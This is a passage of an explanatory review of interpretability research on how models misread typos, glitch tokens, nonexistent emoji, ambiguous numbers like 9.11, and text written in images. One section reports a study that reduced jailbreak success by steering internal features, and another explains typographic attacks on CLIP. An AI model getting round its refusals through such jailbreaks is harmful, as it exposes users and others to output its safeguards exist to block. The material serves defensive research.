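Results on MMLU-CF, a version of the test designed to avoid questions found in models' training data, raise doubts about the size of the effect. Typos in 75% of words lowered Llama's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%, and the number of active features rose by about 10%. The drop in accuracy was about half that on the original test, despite fifteen times as many typos. Llama may have memorised some of the original questions, in which case a single typo might stop it from recognising them. This would be a different failure from building an answer on irrelevant features.

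Some of the extra activity may help the model recover the intended word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that seem to do this in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Ablating the "typo neurons" in the smallest Llama model lowered its performance on misspelled inputs from 0.69 to 0.46, while ablating random neurons lowered it only to 0.61. But ablating the typo neurons also lowered performance on clean inputs from 1.00 to 0.73, so they evidently have other functions too. The method also can't distinguish heads that repair typos from heads that typos disrupt. Counting extra SAE features has the same limitation, since the count is the same whether the features cause the error or help correct it.

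### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the SAE's two signs of an unfamiliar input in a single number, which they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The left term is the SAE's squared reconstruction error for the activation vector x, divided by s, the median error on the SAE's training data. An activation with the median error contributes 1, and one with three times that error contributes 3.

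The right-hand term measures how unusual the active features are. zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it was active. With natural logarithms, a feature active in 1% of examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, so at strength 2 it adds 9.2. A feature active in half the examples adds nothing, and one active in 90% has a weight of about −2.2, so it lowers the score. The term depends on the strength of the active features as well as their number, so one rare feature at strength 2 adds as much as two equally rare features at strength 1.

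The score can therefore miss inputs that are unfamiliar because they lack expected features. Most SAE features are active in far fewer than half of examples, so a missing feature usually lowers the score and makes the input look more ordinary. Under Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, by contrast, an image looks novel because the expected features are weak.

For the small GPT-2 model, the average score was 527.9 for clean stories, 568.7 when half the words contained typos, 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, whose spelling the researchers hadn't altered. The score responds to several kinds of unfamiliarity, so a high score doesn't mean the text is damaged. Suresh and colleagues intended the two terms to have a similar scale, but the left term should be near 1 for typical text, so averages above 500 suggest that the right term accounts for almost all of the score.

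The score is still useful for detecting misspelled text. With typos in 20% of words, it was higher for the misspelled passage than the clean one in about 82% of pairs, compared with 76% for a standard measure of distance from the training data and 57% for the uncertainty of the model's predictions. The score also helped the researchers choose training examples. Finetuning the model on high-scoring misspelled passages reduced its later errors on such text slightly more than finetuning on low-scoring passages. The losses differed by about 3%.

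### Whether the extra features cause the errors

A feature can reliably indicate unfamiliar input without causing the error. Suresh and colleagues tested whether correcting the features would correct the behaviour, using Spoken-SQuAD, a set of questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed badly. Each passage has a clean original. The researchers finetuned a small set of added weights in Llama 3.1 8B to move the layer 19 features of transcribed passages toward the average for clean ones. They trained on 5,000 pairs of passages and tested on 5,351 other items, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

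| | Transcribed passages | Clean passages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 49.45% | 59.97% | 10.52 points |
| After finetuning | 58.33% | 67.88% | 9.55 points |

Suresh and colleagues emphasise that the finetuned model did almost as well on bad transcripts as the original model had done on clean text. But the finetuned model also improved on clean text, by nearly 8 points, so the gap between clean and bad transcripts shrank by only about 1 point. If the method had mainly removed features triggered by transcription errors, it should have helped much less on passages without those errors. The finetuning may instead have adapted the model to this kind of passage in general. Applying the same procedure to clean passages alone would show how much of the gain depends on bad transcripts.

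They used a similar method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of the 100 features most correlated with success, while unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. They then finetuned Llama to move its features for successful jailbreaks toward the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.09%, and the model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than before, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything.

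This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't show that spurious features cause jailbreaks to succeed. The finetuning trained the model to enter the internal state it typically has just before a refusal, which should produce more refusals whatever had made the jailbreaks work. The difference in feature counts also arises partly because the researchers selected the features for their correlation with success.

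### Extra features or a failing autoencoder

All of these feature counts come from SAEs, and an SAE, like the model itself, can fail on unfamiliar activations. Suppose ordinary text produces activations along (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an SAE learns these two directions as its features. A misspelled word then produces the activation (0.6, 0.8), a direction the model uses for a single property. The SAE reconstructs this activation exactly by combining its two features, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8. The number of active SAE features rises from one to two, even though the model is representing only one property.

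Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, show that SAEs can fail even when every part of an input is familiar. They generated artificial activations from known features and withheld some combinations from training. For example, an SAE might see features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The SAEs failed to recover the true features on the withheld combinations, and more training data didn't fix this.

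The SAE's errors came mainly from its dictionary, whose directions were often far from the true ones. Replacing the encoder with an algorithm that calculates a new sparse code for each input did not really help. When the same algorithm used the true dictionary, a simple classifier trained on the codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 possible features. Scrambled text also consists of familiar parts in new combinations, so its SAE codes may be unreliable for the same reason. However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how well the SAEs recovered the features, not whether the number of active codes rose.

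Suresh and colleagues anticipate part of the objection. They accept that SAEs with different starting weights learn different features, but argue that their method depends only on the overall shape of the space the features cover, so no single feature has to be correct. When they repeated the energy-score experiments with three new SAEs, the results were nearly identical. They also assume that the SAE explains most of the variance in the activations and was trained with the usual L1 penalty on the sum of its codes.

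The agreement between SAEs rules out an accident of one set of starting weights, but they could all share a weakness from being trained on clean text. The SAEs trained on noise in the 2025 study avoid this problem. However, that experiment tested what features mean and didn't show that noise activates more features than photographs do.

Nor does a high share of explained variance guarantee that an SAE captures most of the content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study the extremely large values that language models produce in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These values can place up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

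unexplained share of the rest ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. An SAE can therefore appear to meet Suresh and colleagues' condition while missing much of the variation between inputs.

Massive activations could also distort the reconstruction term of the energy score. If the component along the dominant direction is 1,000 and the rest of the vector has length 10, a 1% error in the large component adds 10² = 100 to the squared error, as much as losing the rest of the vector. A small change in the size of the massive activation could then look like a complete failure to represent the text.

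It is unclear how far this affects the typo experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first token, and excluding that token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% at the layer Delisle and Tan examined. They also found that the most important features often fail to recur when SAEs that keep a fixed number of codes are retrained, but with the L1 penalty that Suresh and colleagues use, 95% to 100% of the 50 most important features did recur. The finding therefore casts more doubt on explained variance as a guarantee than on the feature counts.

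*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) images activated different features, even in SAEs that fix the number of active features. GPT-5.5 wrote a description of each feature, and the descriptions of the active features tended to fit OOD images less well. The hypothesis of Suresh and colleagues predicts this, but these SAEs had also learned only from ordinary images, so they may have lacked features for the unfamiliar ones.

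Evidence that doesn't depend on an SAE would be more convincing. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the distances between neighbouring token vectors to estimate how many dimensions a single prompt's vectors occupy. In Llama 3 8B and three other models, this number peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling the tokens raised the peak. Prompts whose words the model predicted poorly also tended to occupy more dimensions. Scrambling therefore changes the model's own activations in a way that could require more features to describe, but this doesn't show that any extra features are irrelevant or that they affect the output.

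The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that the peak was much lower for random text. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that such studies compare the last tokens of many prompts, whereas their own study compares all the tokens within one prompt. The vectors within a scrambled prompt may spread out even as the model's final states for different scrambled prompts become more alike. This convergence would resemble the drift toward a constant answer that Kang and colleagues found in classifiers.

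Training a new SAE on a mixture of clean and misspelled text could help to decide between these explanations. Researchers would first remove the dominant direction from the activations and add it back to the SAE's reconstruction, as Delisle and Tan do. If misspelled text still activated more features, the SAE's unfamiliarity with typos couldn't be the reason.

The researchers would then suppress the extra features while the model answered misspelled questions and compare the result with suppressing equally strong features chosen at random. If the extra features mislead the model, suppressing them should raise its accuracy, and adding them at their usual strength to correctly spelled questions should cause errors. If they help the model recover the intended words, suppressing them should lower accuracy more than suppressing the random features does. If they play no particular role in the answer,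 suppressing them should have no more effect than suppressing the random features.

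## Words and symbols a language model cannot represent

Suresh and colleagues' story model read single characters, but most language models use a vocabulary of tens of thousands of longer tokens. A few of these, which researchers call glitch tokens, confuse a model even when the user spells everything correctly. A model can also fail when producing output, if it is about to write a symbol that doesn't exist, such as a seahorse emoji.

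### The discovery of glitch tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident while grouping GPT models' token vectors into clusters of related words. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a space in front), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings were unrelated to the clusters, but many of their vectors lay close to the average of all the token vectors.

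When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions sometimes responded to " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana." The researchers then had this version repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and retested on ChatGPT the few thousand that seemed to cause trouble. This left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall, insult the user or produce unrelated words.

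The GPT-3 model's answers also varied at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens had nearly equal logits, so tiny rounding errors changed which one the model chose.

### How a username became a token

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary before they train the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. Any frequent string in the sample can become a token, whether or not it is useful.

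Commenters on Rumbelow and Watkins's post traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by posting one number at a time. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were members. Willison reports that another member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there, and that GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". The usernames were probably common in the text used to build the tokeniser, but posts containing only a number are poor training material, so the developers may have filtered them out before training the model. OpenAI hasn't released the data, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

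Merging can also create useless tokens without any filtering. " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 in GPT-2's vocabulary, and " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090. Once the longer token existed, the tokeniser almost never used the shorter one.

### Why the vectors stay untrained

A model looks up the vector for each input token, called its embedding, in a table with one row per token. Training adjusts the row eₜ in response to errors only when token t occurs in the text. At every other step, the only possible change comes from weight decay:

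eₜ ← (1 − ηλ)eₜ

Here η is the size of the training step and λ is the strength of the weight decay. If λ is zero, the row of an absent token keeps its random starting value. If ηλ is 0.00001, the row shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 300,000 steps. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes both outcomes. Either way, the later layers receive a vector that contains no information about the string.

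The output side works differently. The model multiplies its final vector, h, by a second table, the unembedding, so that the logit for token t is uₜ · h. Softmax compares all the tokens, so training adjusts every row at every step. When t isn't the correct next token, the update is

uₜ ← uₜ − ηpₜh

where pₜ is the probability the model gave it. This lowers the token's logit for similar final vectors. A token that never occurs in training is never correct, so its logit keeps falling until its probability is negligible. The model therefore has trouble both reading the token and writing it.

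In GPT-J, an open model with separate tables for input and output embeddings, the 28 tokens nearest the average embedding were all between 0.061 and 0.065 from it. Embeddings that had shrunk almost to zero would produce this pattern, but so would embeddings that started out very small. GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, so the output updates also move the embeddings of absent tokens. This may explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found that glitch tokens in the largest GPT-2 model tended to be as far as possible from the average.

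Rarity explains some cases less well than others. The token " petertodd" produced some of the strangest replies, but a colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that GPT had definitely read Peter Todd's website. The model may still have seen the token too rarely to learn a good vector for it, or the strange replies may have another cause.

### Finding glitch tokens from the weights

If a lack of training causes the problem, the affected tokens should be identifiable from the model's weights. Land and Bartolo therefore looked for candidates in the weights before trying any prompts. In models with separate input and output embedding tables, they looked for unusually short embeddings. In models with a shared table, they started from rows they knew the model had never used, such as those that pad the table to a convenient size. Training pushes the output rows of all tokens absent from the training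 data in roughly the same direction, so a token whose row points the same way as the unused ones is probably undertrained.

The researchers then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. A token failed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Typically, 5% to 50% of the candidates failed, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, that is about 50 to 500 tokens.

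The weights therefore narrow the search considerably, but many suspicious tokens pass this test. The test also doesn't distinguish between failing to understand a token and understanding it but being unable to write it. Some commenters on the original post tricked ChatGPT into writing a few of the tokens it usually avoided.

Glitch tokens have also appeared in more recent models. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a search of the two models' 128,000-token vocabulary that asked the models to repeat each string. They mistook " Nameeee" sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression, which suggests that they had trouble reading it as well as writing it.

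### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has no seahorse emoji. In 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT and other chatbots answered that there was one, then printed a fish, a horse or a series of sea creatures. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 failed in this way and that Claude did little better.

Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, offered an explanation in the 2025 post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* To write a token, a model has to produce a final vector that gives that token the highest logit. For an emoji, this vector seems to combine the subject with a component for emoji in general. Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes a short version of the argument, credited to Brian Huang, in which the model builds a "seahorse plus emoji" vector, no token matches it,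 and the closest available token is a fish emoji.

Suppose the final vector has just three components, for sea creatures, horses and emoji, with values (1, 0.8, 1). If the model had only three tokens to choose from, it would calculate:

| Token | Output vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 47% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 1.8 | 39% |
| The word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 14% |

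A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 1) would have had a logit of 2.8, easily the highest. Since it doesn't exist, softmax divides 100% of the probability among the other candidates, and the fish gets the largest share without being marked as a substitute.

Many models write an emoji as several tokens, each standing for one or more bytes, so an emoji doesn't need its own token. But no sequence of bytes stands for a seahorse emoji.

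After the model prints the fish, the fish becomes part of its input, and the model may then detect the mistake. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, a poll of six models by an AI company, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the seahorse emoji had joined Unicode in 2020 and printed a squid. It then identified the squid and wrote that there was probably no seahorse emoji. Other models print one wrong emoji after another.

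### What the logit lens shows

Vogel's evidence came from the logit lens, a method that nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced using GPT-2. A model normally multiplies only its final vector by the unembedding table. The logit lens does the same with the vector hₗ after each earlier layer l:

logits at layer l = U · norm(hₗ)

U is the unembedding table and norm is the model's final normalisation step. The result is a ranking of tokens at each layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 was given a sentence about a "model with 175". The middle layers favoured "million" and the later layers favoured a comma, but the correct word was "billion".

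In *The Model Has No Seahorse*, Spicker (2026) reports that Vogel used the lens and found, in the late layers, something that functioned like a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", before the model wrote a different emoji. Spicker lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 among the models involved. Of these, only Llama 3 has public weights, so Vogel can't have used the lens on the other three. The claim that they fail in the same way is inferred from their similar answers.

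The lens also misses much of the information a model carries. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage in which the next word should repeat an earlier "plasma". The word reached the top of the ranking only in the last few layers, although the model must have carried the information from the earlier "plasma" in some form. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest in an earlier one.

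Another problem is that the lens assumes all layers represent information in the same coordinates. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that it worked well on GPT-2 small, where the model's eventual choice typically ranked 43rd or better at every layer. But part of this success came from a built-in bias toward common tokens, without which the typical rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910. This matters less for the seahorse, since the relevant readings came from late layers and "seahorse" is not a common word.

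*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which uses the lens to study which language a model reasons in, treats the lens's readings as suggestive rather than as evidence of causation. The same caution applies to Vogel's explanation, because Vogel observed the "seahorse" and "emoji" readings and the wrong emoji but inferred the causal link between them. Steering would test that link better. If the explanation is right, weakening the component for sea creatures should make the model print a horse instead of a fish, and removing the emoji component should make it write the word "seahorse".

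The lens also doesn't explain why the model says the emoji exists, usually before it prints any emoji. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes two suggestions from Vogel. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so the training data may contain the same mistake, or the model may generalise from the many other sea animals in Unicode, as a person might. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

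### Whether newer models still fail

Results from late 2025 and early 2026 are mixed. In one Opper poll, all six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, answered that a seahorse emoji exists. In another, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 correctly answered that it doesn't, but GPT-5 answered that it does. In a third, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right. Mistral Large produced a shark and a blowfish and labelled both incorrect. It also called the octopus the official seahorse emoji on some platforms, noted that it was technically an octopus, and still stated that the Unicode standard has a separate seahorse character.

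Each poll is a single run, and a model may answer differently the next time. Still, the polls show that a model can avoid the error without a new symbol in its vocabulary. Spicker seems wrong to argue that factual training can't fix the problem, on the grounds that the model's knowledge is correct and it lacks only a way to express it. The failing models had incorrect information about Unicode, and the successful ones needed only to say that the emoji doesn't exist.

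Developers may have fixed just this one famous example, or the newer models may have learned the answer from the many articles about it. Asking about other plausible emoji that don't exist would show whether the improvement is more general.

### Predicting and repairing the two failures

Glitch tokens result from faulty weights for a single token, and a researcher can check every token in the vocabulary. The seahorse error occurs only when a model treats a symbol as real and that symbol doesn't exist. A researcher can use a list of Unicode characters to see which symbols are missing, but not which of those a model treats as real. Nor can the researcher inspect a missing emoji's output weights, because the output table has no row for it.

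Glitch tokens are also easier to repair. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing the text for the tokeniser and the model in the same way, and checking for undertrained tokens after training. Developers can also remove a bad token from the vocabulary, so that the tokeniser splits the string into smaller, well-trained pieces. The model would then process " SolidGoldMagikarp" like any other unfamiliar name made of familiar tokens, though such names can cause errors of a different kind. For the seahorse emoji, Spicker proposes letting a model check a list of what it can write, but it would be simpler to train the model on which emoji exist.

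Few cases of confusion have as complete an explanation as glitch tokens. The text used to build the tokenizer differs from the text used to train the model, so some tokens rarely or never appear in training. Researchers can work out from the training rule how this affects particular weights, and identify likely failures before seeing the model fail. The explanation also accounts for differences between models that use one embedding table for both input and output and models that use two. But it doesn't predict what the model will write instead, and nobody has explained why ChatGPT turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute".

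A direct test would be to train only the input embedding of the SolidGoldMagikarp token, using sentences that contain the name. A model with separate input and output embedding tables should then be able to answer questions about SolidGoldMagikarp but still be unable to write the token. Training the token's row in the output table as well should enable the model to write it.

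## Inputs that carry two readings

A glitch token confuses a model because training never gave the token a useful representation. An ambiguous input can cause an error even though each of its readings is familiar. "9.11" can be a decimal, a date, a Bible verse or a software version. As a decimal it is smaller than 9.8, but as a date, verse or version number it comes after 9.8. A network can fail by choosing a reading that the context doesn't support, or by mixing two readings. It has learned both readings and has to select between them, whereas in the bracket task a network might have learned only one of the two rules that fitted the training data.

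### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

In July 2024, GPT-4o and two Chinese chatbots, Kimi and Doubao, gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger. According to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024), ChatGPT and Kimi corrected themselves once users added "in terms of numerical value". This suggests they could compare decimals but had interpreted the question differently. However, a chatbot may also change its answer because someone asks again.

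In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce investigated why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, wrongly answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents the database behind Transluce's tool, which contains another language model's description of every neuron in Llama. For a given prompt, the tool grouped the most active neurons by description, and the user could suppress a group and have the model answer again. When Llama made the mistake, the active groups included neurons for dates and for Bible verses, and suppressing such neurons corrected it.

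Correcting the answer by suppressing the neurons is better evidence than the neurons' descriptions, but it has limits. A neuron described as responding to Bible verses may also respond to other numbered items, so suppressing it might remove a general tendency to compare the two parts of a number separately. The question also has only two likely answers, so a fairly crude disturbance could change the wrong one to the right one. A correction is therefore stronger evidence if it holds for many pairs of numbers and if suppressing other, equally active neurons doesn't produce it.

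A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce* used the same tool on a different error. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no rs, and the active neurons included a group for Indian cities and currency, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed that group, the model counted two. This is an encouraging anecdote, but the reader didn't report suppressing other neurons for comparison.

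*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to tokenisation instead. A tokeniser often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so a model that compares the last tokens will find 11 larger. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) that fits this account, Qwen2.5-7B compared 9.11 with 9.8 and wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The two explanations are compatible, since comparing the parts separately is the right method for dates, verses and version numbers, and the tokens make that method easy to apply.

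Tokenisation alone can't explain why the same model sometimes gets the comparison right. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested the Llama model that Transluce had studied and found that its answer depended on the prompt format. It was wrong in at least 95% of runs in the chat format and right every time in a plainer one. In a question-and-answer format, it always failed on 9.8 and 9.11 but was right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. A model that always compared the digits after the point as whole numbers would have got all three of those wrong. The fame of September 11 might make 9.11 a special case, although the model also failed on 10.9 and 10.11.

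Sandoval then selected eight neurons that were more active in the failing format than in the working one. Neither suppressing nor steering them fixed the error. This doesn't contradict Transluce's result, because a neuron for dates that was equally active in both formats would not have been among the eight. Replacing the output of the attention block in layer 10 with its output from the working format did fix the error. The reverse replacement made the model fail in the working format, and replacements at layers 9 and 11 had no such effect.

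There are two reasons to treat this as preliminary. The paper's main text lists the question-and-answer format as the one that always fails, but its appendix gives a prompt in that format as the one that always works. Sandoval also reports that any eight even-numbered heads in layer 10 are enough for the repair and that odd-numbered heads never work. That would be surprising, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neighbouring heads together with their weights would usually leave the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason for training to make odd and even heads differ.

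Newer models get the original question right. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered no. But *9.9 vs 9.11* (Liang, 2025) found that some models had developed the opposite problem and treated version numbers as decimals. Asked "which version is bigger", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its choice in terms of decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused versions with decimals. These informal tests, from July 2025, suggest that developers had strengthened the decimal reading without making the models much better at using context to choose between the readings.

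### Mixing numbers and strings

With 9.11, the model has to name one number, so one reading appears to win outright. A task with a graded answer can reveal a mixture. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. As numbers, 199 and 200 are almost the same. As strings of digits they have nothing in common, while 100 and 200 differ by a single digit. The researchers fitted the ratings with

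rating = α + β × (string similarity) + γ × (numerical similarity)

where string similarity depends on how many digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. On average, numerical similarity alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, string similarity alone for 21%, and the two together for 73%. Marking the numbers as strings, by writing str() around them, changed the separate figures to 41% and 31%. Marking them as integers changed them to 65% and 16%. The context shifted the balance between the readings but didn't eliminate either.

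Mixing numerical similarity with string similarity can lead to wrong decisions. In one scenario, the model had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791 parts per million when the required concentration was 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube that shared more digits with the target in 37% of such three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in less than 1% of either kind. Probes could read both types of similarity from Llama's activations, but Marjieh and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so they could not show that the string information caused the wrong choices.

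Some errors in comparing numbers have a simpler cause, which is the order the numbers appear in. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), when two numbers were in different notations, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second. The best model of about this size reached only 70% accuracy, although probes on the models' activations did much better.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

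CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can classify a picture by picking the best match from a list of labels. When OpenAI's researchers put a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a dog that was classified as a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture. Such errors are known as typographic attacks. The apple picture is ambiguous only in a limited sense, since a person can see both the apple and the note. But the list usually doesn't include "an apple with a note saying iPod", so CLIP has to pick a label for either the object or the word.

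Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) traced this weakness to neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another, described in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. If later computations receive only such a neuron's activity, they can't distinguish activity caused by an object from activity caused by writing.

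The effect can be very large. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times received a probability of 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat". The gap between the two logits must therefore have been

ln(95.5 / 0.2) ≈ 6.2

The neurons explain how writing can contribute to the logit for an object, but not why it contributed 6.2 more than the visible animal.

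### Attention heads that carry the text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated how writing in an image affects CLIP's answer. They studied transformer versions of CLIP, which divide a picture into patches and collect information about the whole picture in an extra vector, the class token. The researchers added misleading words to photographs, then trained some probes to identify the object from the class token and others to identify the word. The object probes improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probes did badly in the early layers, improved abruptly in the second half of the network and were over 99% accurate at the end.

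To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score, which for a single picture is

score = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

A few heads had very high scores, and the word became readable only after the layers that contained them. Starting with the highest score, the researchers stopped heads from writing to the class token, one after another. They skipped any head whose removal didn't help on labelled pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a full percentage point. At most about 10% of a model's heads ended up in the ablated group. The results for one of the five models were:

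| Test pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 with added words | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| RTA-100 (real photographs with written labels) | 54.4% | 71.0% |
| Disentangling (real photographs with written labels) | 50.6% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Food-101, ordinary | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Aircraft, ordinary | 36.4% | 34.6% |

On ImageNet-100, the added words had lowered this model's accuracy by about 28 points, and the ablation reduced that drop to about 7. Part of the remaining drop may occur because the words cover the object. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only slightly, but these tests mostly don't require reading. Accuracy would probably fall more on tasks such as recognising a product from its packaging, and Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading it.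 Their method also protects only the class token, so systems that pass the vectors for individual patches to a language model could still pick up the text.

A second experiment varied the heads' influence instead of removing it. Each head divides its attention between the class token and the picture. Misleading words had less effect when the researchers shifted attention away from the picture, and more when they shifted it towards the picture. This graded response is stronger evidence than ablation alone that the heads carry the text reading. It also contrasts with the chest X-ray study by Muhumuza and Kalenzi, in which ablating a head that attended to text hardly changed the diagnoses.

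### Why one reading wins

Removing a reading doesn't explain why it won. Suppose the visible apple adds 3 to the logit for "apple", the note adds 5 to the logit for "iPod", and these are the only two labels. CLIP then gives "iPod" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. Ablating the heads that carry the text removes the 5, and the probability of "apple" rises to 95%. The same ablation would have worked if the note had added 4 or 10, so its success doesn't explain why the note added 5.

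*Dyslexify* reports that the highest-scoring head in the smallest model attended more to pictures that contained writing, including ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright notices. The head therefore seems to respond to the presence of text, whether or not the text names the object. This helps explain why text influences the model's reading of a picture, but not why it outweighs the visible object.

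The reason is probably CLIP's training data. CLIP learned from pictures and captions from the web, where the words on a sign or package often reappear in the caption, so giving those words a lot of weight would usually help it match pictures to captions. One could test this by training two copies of CLIP, one of them without the pictures whose writing matches their captions, and comparing how strongly a note affects each. A good explanation should also predict how small the note must be before CLIP labels the picture an apple.

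The work on 9.11 has the same limitation. Transluce's intervention weakened one group of neurons, and Sandoval's replaced a whole attention output with one from a prompt that the model already answered correctly. Neither result explains why the chat format makes the wrong answer more likely, or predicts which other pairs of numbers models will compare incorrectly.

### Ambiguous words and questions

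Language models resolve most ambiguous words without trouble. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories in which invented words each replaced two real ones. "Structalade", for instance, replaced both "structure" and "marmelade". The models' activations for such words reflected the meaning that fitted the context. When the two original words were closely related, as with "papango" for "mango" and "papaya", the activations stayed general rather than becoming specific to one fruit. Ambiguity still made the models less accurate at generating passages that contained the ambiguous words or their synonyms.

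These contexts normally pointed to one meaning, because each invented word had replaced a particular real one. A sentence is harder when its context leaves both readings open. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that most language models were poor at identifying ambiguous sentences when prompted, and that some tended to answer yes whatever the sentence. Yet probes on the models' activations could reliably distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones. A model can only represent readings it has learned, so *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as partly a property of the model. It found that larger models tended to produce more of a question's valid answers.

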